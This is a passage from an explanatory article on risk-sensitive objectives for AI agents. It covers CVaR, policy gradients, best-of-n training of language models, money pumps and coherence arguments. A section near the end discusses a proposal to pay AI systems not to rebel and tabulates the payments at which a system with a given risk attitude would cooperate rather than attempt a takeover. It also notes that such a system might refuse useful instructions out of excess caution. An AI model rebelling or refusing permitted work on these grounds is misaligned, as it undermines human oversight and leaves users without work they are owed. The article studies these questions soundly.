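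Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that this procedure can settle on a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. This can happen in a variation on the four-state example where the program can leave with a sure amount before the first random move. If it stays and reaches A, it can choose X, which pays 0 or 20, or Z, which pays 1 or 3. In B it has no choice and receives 8 or 20.

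At level 0.5, the static CVaR is 4 for entering and planning X, and 2 for entering and planning Z. But in A, Z is worth 1 and X is worth 0, so the greedy program takes Z. If the sure amount is 1.5, the program enters because 1.5 is less than 2, the static CVaR of entering and planning Z. It should have entered and taken X, for 4, under the static criterion. It should have taken the sure amount under the nested criterion, because entering is then worth only 1.

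An agent of this kind can be naive or sophisticated, depending on whether it predicts its own later choices. The usual distributional method is sophisticated because it learns returns under those choices, so its predictions include the switch to Z. A planner that searches for the best static policy at each step, takes the first action and then searches again is naive because its predictions leave out the switch. The two choose differently when offered a sure amount of 3.

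| Method | Choice rule | Sure 1.5 on offer | Sure 3 on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target carried in the state | resolute | enters, takes X in A | enters, takes X in A |
| Static problem solved again at every step | naive | enters, takes Z in A | enters, takes Z in A |
| Greedy choice from learned distributions | sophisticated | enters, takes Z in A | leaves with 3 |
| Nested CVaR | changed preference | leaves with 1.5 | leaves with 3 |

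Lim and Malik's remedy is to carry a threshold forward from step to step, which brings the distributional method back to the target-based one.

Gagne and Dayan compared three of these approaches in a simulated grid. An agent starts in the top-left corner, gains 3 by leaving on the right, loses 2 by leaving on the left and loses 15 if it slips off the bottom. Moving right carries twice the risk of slipping down a row. At a CVaR level of 0.18, the agent that committed to the starting criterion headed right everywhere, even in the bottom row. The agent that applied CVaR afresh in each state set off to the right but turned back after slipping. The nested agent took the left exit immediately.

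Gagne and Dayan computed the committed policy with Chow and colleagues' algorithm, which Hau and colleagues refuted two years later, so the policy may not be optimal. Their explanation of why it takes risks in the bottom row still holds. Runs that reach that row already belong to the worst share of outcomes as judged from the start, so the committed agent evaluates what follows at a level closer to 1, where CVaR is closer to the mean.

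### Policy gradients

Designers can also adjust the policy directly, without a value equation. For each run, let R be the return and let G be the sum of the gradients, with respect to the policy's parameters θ, of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. Ordinary policy gradient methods estimate the gradient of the mean return by averaging R·G over many runs. Updating θ along this gradient makes the actions in runs with high returns more likely.

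For a distortion risk measure, Pachal and colleagues express the gradient through the distribution function F of the return. Rearranging their formula gives

gradient = E[U(R)·G], where U is a function with slope w′(1 − F(x)) at each return x.

The program therefore takes an ordinary expected-utility step, using a utility function U that it derives from its current returns. For CVaR, U comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with the current value-at-risk as its target. For Ben's rule, the slope of U falls from 2 at the worst return to 0 at the best. U changes with F as the policy improves, so a sequence of expected-utility steps can optimise a criterion that is not an expected utility.

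These steps produce a fixed policy, judged from the start of the run. The agent acts resolutely because it does not re-evaluate that policy during the run. But the best static policy may depend on the rewards received so far, and a network whose only input is the current state cannot represent such a policy. Adding the running return as an input removes that restriction. Sampling is still a problem at extreme levels, because few runs fall in the part of the distribution that the criterion measures. At level 0.05, only about five in a hundred do.

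A gradient method may also stop at a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads upwards. Pachal and colleagues derive the second derivatives of the objective as well, and use them in a Newton method. Each update maximises a quadratic approximation of the objective minus a penalty proportional to the cube of the step length, which keeps the step within the region where the approximation is good. They prove that the method reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero and no direction curves noticeably upwards. To reach accuracy ε, it needs on the order of ε^(−3.5) runs, the same order as the corresponding method for the mean, so halving ε takes about eleven times as many runs. An earlier first-order method for distortion risk measures needs only about four times as many runs when ε is halved, but it can stop at a saddle point.

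The theorem guarantees only something close to a local maximum, which may not be the best policy. It also assumes that the weighting function has bounded first, second and third derivatives, which excludes CVaR because its weighting function has a kink. Ben's p² and the best-of-n functions satisfy the assumption.

Pachal and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulations: walking near a cliff, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a humanoid body. In all three, it found a risk-seeking policy with a higher mean return than the policy its risk-neutral version found. The risk-neutral version aims to maximise mean return, so its runs must have stopped short of the best policy. The gain is evidence that a risk-seeking objective can help the search for a policy, perhaps by encouraging exploration, but it is little evidence about whether that objective is a good goal.

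### Learning the weighting function from choices

These methods need a weighting function. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer it from a person's choices between pairs of gambles. They start with a finite list of candidate functions and give each the same probability. After each choice, the program updates the probabilities and picks the next question based on the answers so far. The update allows for mistakes, which people may make because they are tired, don't fully know their own preferences, or find the two gambles nearly equal.

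One of their sample questions lists the losses of two portfolios at every tenth percentile. Interpolating between these figures gives the following average losses in the worst part of each distribution.

| Share of outcomes | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 11.0 | 9.75 |
| Worst 20% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Worst 30% | 8.33 | 9.17 |

A person who uses CVaR at level 0.1 chooses B, and one who uses it at level 0.3 chooses A. The question therefore distinguishes these two people, but we learn nothing from it about someone who uses level 0.2.

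Liu and colleagues prove that, for any two candidates, some question separates them unless one is a multiple of the other. A finite set of questions is therefore enough to identify the right candidate. After m questions, the error shrinks at the rate exp(−cm + O(√(m log m))), where c is a positive constant, so it eventually falls exponentially. Similar candidates take longer to tell apart because the values that two functions assign to a gamble differ by at most a multiple of the largest gap between the functions, so a small gap leaves the person close to indifferent on every question.

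The guarantee applies only to choosing from the list. If none of the candidates describes the person, or if she does not have rank-dependent preferences, more answers will not reveal the right objective. This is a real concern because comonotonic independence did no better than full independence in an experiment by Wakker, Erev and Weber.

Liu and colleagues optimise the chosen criterion by extending Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They add a network that estimates the whole quantile function of the cost. Earlier work estimated a single quantile, which ties the program to one criterion. With all the quantiles, switching to another criterion only requires changing the weights.

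### Training language models for the best of several attempts

Developers of language models often have a model attempt a problem several times and keep the best answer, so the best of n attempts is a natural training objective. If each answer is either right or wrong and one attempt succeeds with probability p, training for this objective multiplies the ordinary gradient for the problem by n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the slope of the weighting function. With eight attempts, that factor is about 7.5 when p is 0.01, 3.8 when p is 0.1 and 0.06 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

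On a single problem with right-or-wrong scoring, this does not change which policy is best, because a higher p is better for every n. It matters because one network has to handle many problems. Suppose version A of a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.5, while version B solves one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. B has the higher average success rate on a single attempt, 0.55 against 0.5. But the probability of at least one success in eight attempts averages 99.6% for A and 91.6% for B.

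Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to account for the later selection step. When a separate scoring model picked one of 32 answers to each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32 rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived unbiased gradient estimates for any number of attempts up to the number sampled in training. They report that the pass@k objective restored progress on hard problem sets where ordinary training had stalled.

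An objective based on the worst outcomes has the opposite effect on hard problems. With right-or-wrong scoring, the CVaR of a single problem at level a is zero until the model's success rate p exceeds 1 − a. At level 0.5, a problem that the model solves less than half the time contributes no gradient. A designer who wants caution can avoid this by applying CVaR to the pooled scores from all the problems, or by mixing it with the mean.

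Both kinds of objective produce a fixed policy for generating each answer, so the model's attitude to risk doesn't change halfway through a solution. When the score has more than two values, best-of-n training can also favour a policy with more variable scores over one with a higher mean. A user who asks such a model for one answer gets a single sample from a policy trained to produce several.

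## Whether risk-sensitive AI agents would be exploitable

The money pumps against rank-dependent agents would matter little for AI if capable systems never had rank-dependent preferences, and a well-known argument concludes that they won't. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) traces this argument to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, who developed it in 2015.

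The argument starts from the claim that if an agent does not choose as if it maximised expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. People will work hard to make AI systems competent, weaker systems will fall out of use, and AI will help improve the rest. Accepting such trades is incompetent, so this pressure should remove the preferences that lead agents to accept them. Sufficiently capable systems will then act as expected-utility maximisers, whatever criterion their designers started with.

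### Where the argument fails

The argument works only if there is a money pump for each of the four axioms behind expected utility, and Bales points out that nobody has found one for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of C, but this is not a sure loss because it gets something in return. The worst-case criterion violates continuity in this way. CVaR at any level above zero satisfies it, as does rank-dependent utility with a continuous weighting function. But these criteria violate independence, for which there is a pump, so the lack of one for continuity does not protect agents that use them from exploitation.

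Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation entirely. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when every director's own ranking is consistent. Boards still survive in highly competitive markets, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other benefits. Immunity to money pumps is useful only if someone is able and willing to run one, and it gives no protection against fraud, threats or better-informed traders. Achieving it also takes effort that developers could spend on, say, a better understanding of financial markets, and exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable for a system that represents the world in fine detail.

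A system that helps to train its successor may not want to remove its own inconsistencies either, because, Bales argues, the successor might then spend resources on outcomes that the original does not value. For any one task, however, the policy with the highest CVaR also maximises expected utility for a utility function that rises up to some target and is flat above it. A CVaR agent that had to hand over the task would therefore choose a successor with this utility function over a copy of itself that recalculates CVaR along the way. But the best target differs between tasks, so the pressure to avoid exploitation favours expected utility within each task without producing one utility function for all of them.

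Even if the conclusion were true, it might not help us predict an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Bales shows that we can still describe it as maximising expected utility if we let the value of each fruit depend on the time. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the conclusion is informative only if we limit what utility can depend on. For the agents considered here, a natural limit is that utility depends only on the total return. Under that limit, an agent that maximises CVaR is a counterexample to the conclusion.

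Bales draws only the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems closer to expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) had also argued for a push in one direction, against Rohin Shah's 2018 claim that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behaviour.

### Whether a theorem links losses to expected utility

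Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies (ones that are worse than another available strategy) unless we can represent it as an expected-utility maximiser. Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists.

Representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's derive expected utility from axioms but do not mention losses. Money-pump arguments connect violations of the axioms to losses, but they assume that the agent follows its current preferences at each choice, and a resolute agent does not. Suppose a resolute agent picks the available plan with the highest CVaR and carries it out. No other available plan can return more in every state, because that plan would have a higher CVaR. The agent therefore never follows a plan that is dominated in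 this sense, yet it violates independence, and no single utility function over returns fits its choices across tasks. This supports Thornley's claim.

Some critics replied that he had defined a coherence theorem too narrowly. They count any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating choice is consistent in some way. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, presents one for a deterministic Markov decision process in which values depend on the final state. Because this theorem doesn't involve chance, it cannot show whether an agent must satisfy independence, which is a condition on preferences between gambles.

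Much of the remaining dispute is about completeness. Thornley argued that no exploitation argument supports completeness for AI, whereas Bales suspects that such an argument succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour. An agent that maximises CVaR is unaffected by this dispute, because it gives every option a number and so can compare them all.

### What an exploiter needs

The sophisticated agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5 will pay a dealer up to 3 to keep X = (0, 20, 8, 20), because it knows that news will make it prefer Y = (1, 1, 10, 10). The dealer's plan depends on several conditions. A designer can remove each of them, but each removal has a drawback.

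**Knowledge of the criterion.** The plan works only if the agent's CVaR level is between about 0.29 and 0.53. Below that range the agent prefers Y from the start, and above it the agent would keep X after learning that the state is 1 or 2. A designer could keep the level secret, but a dealer can infer it from the agent's choices, and secrecy makes it harder for users to pick a suitable system. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, want developers to publish how systems with different risk attitudes have performed, and a dealer could read those records too.

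**Control over when information arrives.** An agent that settles all its choices in advance and ignores later news cannot change its mind. In the example, it gets X, worth 4, instead of the best plan that uses the news, worth 5. In a long task the loss would be far greater, because the agent would have to act without observing anything after the start. Applying CVaR at every stage also prevents the reversal, but the agent then chooses Y, with a mean payoff of 5.5, over X, with a mean of 12, and will pay to change when news arrives. Even without an adversary, news can arrive in an order that causes a loss, as Bales notes, but only an adversary will look for every weakness.

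The dealer's plan fails against a resolute agent that carries a fixed target forward, but that target may stop suiting the agent's situation. If the target is 10 and the agent unexpectedly receives 100, it has no reason to refuse someone who asks for the other 90, because its objective doesn't increase above the target. It would have a reason if its objective also gave some weight to the mean, but its caution would still depend on an outdated target. Recalculating the target after each surprise would fix that, but it would also let the dealer exploit the agent again, since he can arrange surprises. A program that loses its memory between sessions has to recalculate the target anyway.

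One small fee hardly matters, but a dealer may be able to charge an AI agent repeatedly. A human victim may notice the pattern and stop trading, but a program whose parameters are fixed after training starts every episode with the same preferences, and the dealer can approach every copy of it. Forbidding such fees would leave a sophisticated agent with Y instead of X − 1, which lowers its mean payoff from 11 to 5.5. A limit on total fees would cap the loss, but all copies would have to share records, and the limit might also block useful purchases such as insurance.

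These predictions need testing on trained agents. In Gagne and Dayan's simulated grid, one agent turned back after slipping, but nobody offered it a trade. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal published by the research organisation Forethought, cites experiments by Kristina Zhang and colleagues on whether language models that learn risk aversion at low stakes keep it at high stakes. None of these experiments tests exploitation. A direct test could train agents by different methods on the choice between X and Y, and let a second program learn what fee to charge and when to release the news. An agent that carries a target should pay nothing, while one that chooses greedily from learned return distributions should pay up to 3.

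### Many episodes and many copies

An agent can lose a great deal without any reversal if it judges each episode separately. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred. An agent that applies CVaR at level 0.5 to each bet values it at −$750 and refuses them all. Over a hundred bets, it forgoes an expected gain of $12,500 to avoid a chance of a net loss that is only about 7% if the tosses are independent.

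| Number of bets | Mean total | Chance of an overall loss | CVaR of the total at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 50% | −$750 |
| 10 | $1,250 | 38% | −$903 |
| 100 | $12,500 | 6.7% | $5,536 |
| 1,000 | $125,000 | about 3 in a million | $102,928 |

With 32 or more bets, the CVaR of the total is positive, so an agent using this criterion would accept the whole series but reject each bet if it evaluated them one at a time.

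An insurer can profit from this without controlling any information. If the agent already holds a thousand of these bets and considers them one at a time, it will pay the insurer up to $750 to take each one. At $500 each, the agent loses $500,000 for certain, although keeping the bets would almost certainly have earned it money. This is not a money pump, because the bets could in principle have lost $750,000.

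The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963 that it can be a fallacy to accept a long series of bets after refusing a single one. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. It would then refuse the last of 1,000 bets however the first 999 turned out, so it prefers 999 bets to 1,000. By the same reasoning it prefers 998 to 999, and so on down to none. The argument relies on independence to infer that an agent that would refuse the last bet after every possible history also prefers, at the start, the series without that bet. CVaR violates independence, so an agent that maximises it can refuse the last bet after every history and still want all 1,000 at the start.

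Johanna Thoma (2019) and other philosophers have used repeated choices to argue against risk aversion. As *Risk-Averse AIs* explains these arguments, with enough independent repetitions, many risk-averse agents would rather choose risk-neutrally every time than cautiously every time. An agent that recognises this may start to act risk-neutrally. The same can happen when many copies of an agent each face the choice once, because each copy may prefer that they all choose risk-neutrally.

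*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends *constant absolute risk aversion*, partly because these arguments do not apply to it. An agent with this attitude has the exponential utility function behind the entropic criterion. Its choices do not depend on its wealth, so if it refuses a bet once, it refuses every independent series of that bet. With the risk aversion in the proposal's main example, the agent values one of these bets at −$681 and a thousand of them at about −$681,000. This is consistent, but by refusing the thousand bets the agent forgoes an almost certain gain. With risk aversion 10,000 times weaker, which the proposal also considers, it would accept even a single bet.

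Whether an agent that maximises CVaR should change its mind depends on which payoffs it counts. A copy that cares only about its own bet has no reason to accept it just because 999 others face the same choice. If its owner cares about the total, the designer should apply the criterion to the pooled result. Pooling makes the bets acceptable only if their results are largely independent. If a single coin decided all thousand bets, they would be comonotonic, and their CVaRs would add up to −$750,000. Copies of one model may have the same faults, so their results may lie between these extremes. If there were a 5% chance that a shared fault made every copy lose at once, the CVaR of the total would fall from about $103,000 under independence to about $17,000.

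### Which attitude to risk an AI should have

*Risk-Averse AIs* aims to make it possible to pay an AI system not to rebel, even if it has goals that its developers did not intend. Its authors want developers to train systems whose utility for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), for example with α = 0.01 per dollar.

The next table compares this function with other attitudes to risk. The system can either rebel or cooperate for a payment. If it rebels, it wins resources worth an enormous sum W if it succeeds and is left with nothing if it fails. It thinks its chance of receiving the payment if it cooperates is one percentage point higher than its chance of rebelling successfully. Each entry is the payment above which the system cooperates, with dollar amounts rounded up.

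| Attitude to risk | 50% chance of success | 60% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.98·W | 0.98·W |
| Ben's weights, linear utility | 0.96·W | 0.97·W |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 0 | 0.91·W |
| Exponential utility, α = 0.01 | $394 | $412 |
| Exponential utility with Ben's weights | $325 | $343 |

CVaR at level 0.5 gives no weight to a rebellion's success until its probability exceeds one half. Above that point, the required payment jumps to most of W. Exponential utility has an upper bound, so even an unlimited prize is worth little more to the system than a few hundred dollars. This bound keeps the required payments small, even when exponential utility is combined with rank-dependent weights.

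The proposal keeps the independence axiom for the sake of stability. A system with exponential utility satisfies all four axioms and is immune to the usual money pumps, so it has less reason to abandon its attitude to risk on reflection. Trainers can also check its choices between gambles without knowing what it already owns, because its preferences do not change when an independent risk is added to every option.

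*Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that a system with too much risk aversion would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, and that a system almost certain its rebellion would succeed might still rebel. It also acknowledges that developers can only train on small gambles, so risk aversion may not carry over to a real chance of taking control. Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion generalised substantially but imperfectly to very high stakes.

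Exponential utility also gives enormous weight to unlikely disasters. With α = 0.01, an agent would give up a nearly certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000. It might refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. CVaR at level 0.5 weights the bad outcome at no more than twice its probability, so an agent that used it would accept the same gamble if the gain were large enough. This is an advantage of rank-dependent caution, because the designer can limit how strongly the agent responds to rare events.

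Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities consider risks to the user rather than to the system's own wealth. Their work received funding from OpenAI. They contrast two designs. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk, while the developer of an *off-the-shelf tool* sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude, and users choose from a menu.

The case for a proxy is strongest when the system represents someone, for instance by arranging her meetings. She may not recognise its choices as hers if they are much bolder or more timid than those she would make. Most people are risk-averse, at least in experiments. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. Some users may have rank-dependent preferences, although Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against treating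 any formal theory as the truth about them.

An AI agent that accurately copies the preferences of a user who violates independence would violate it too, and a dealer could make offers to software far more often than to a person. The agent would also have to decide whether to follow the user's initial preferences or her current ones. If it follows her current preferences at every step, it will pay the dealer's fee with her money.

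Clatterbuck and colleagues favour off-the-shelf tools, for different reasons. Methods for measuring people's attitudes to risk give inconsistent results, and some users would choose reckless agents that endanger others. People may also want caution in each decision but not its long-run result. In a hypothetical comparison they take from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44.4% for the aggressive one.

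A tool still needs a default for users whose attitudes to risk are unknown. Lara Buchak's principle is to assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver needs her passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also complain about losing the chance of a gain, so a cautious default is also a choice about risk that the developer has to defend.

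The two proposals are compatible, because one concerns the system's wealth and the other the user's. Some traders are cautious about their own money, and hedge funds already pay them in ways that make them less cautious with the fund's. A developer could likewise train a system to have exponential utility for its own pay, and then tie that pay to how well it serves the user. If the user has rank-dependent preferences, whether the dealer can profit depends on the contract. The system will refuse to pay the dealer's fee if its own pay depends on the user's initial ranking of whole plans, but will agree if its pay depends on her current ranking at each step.
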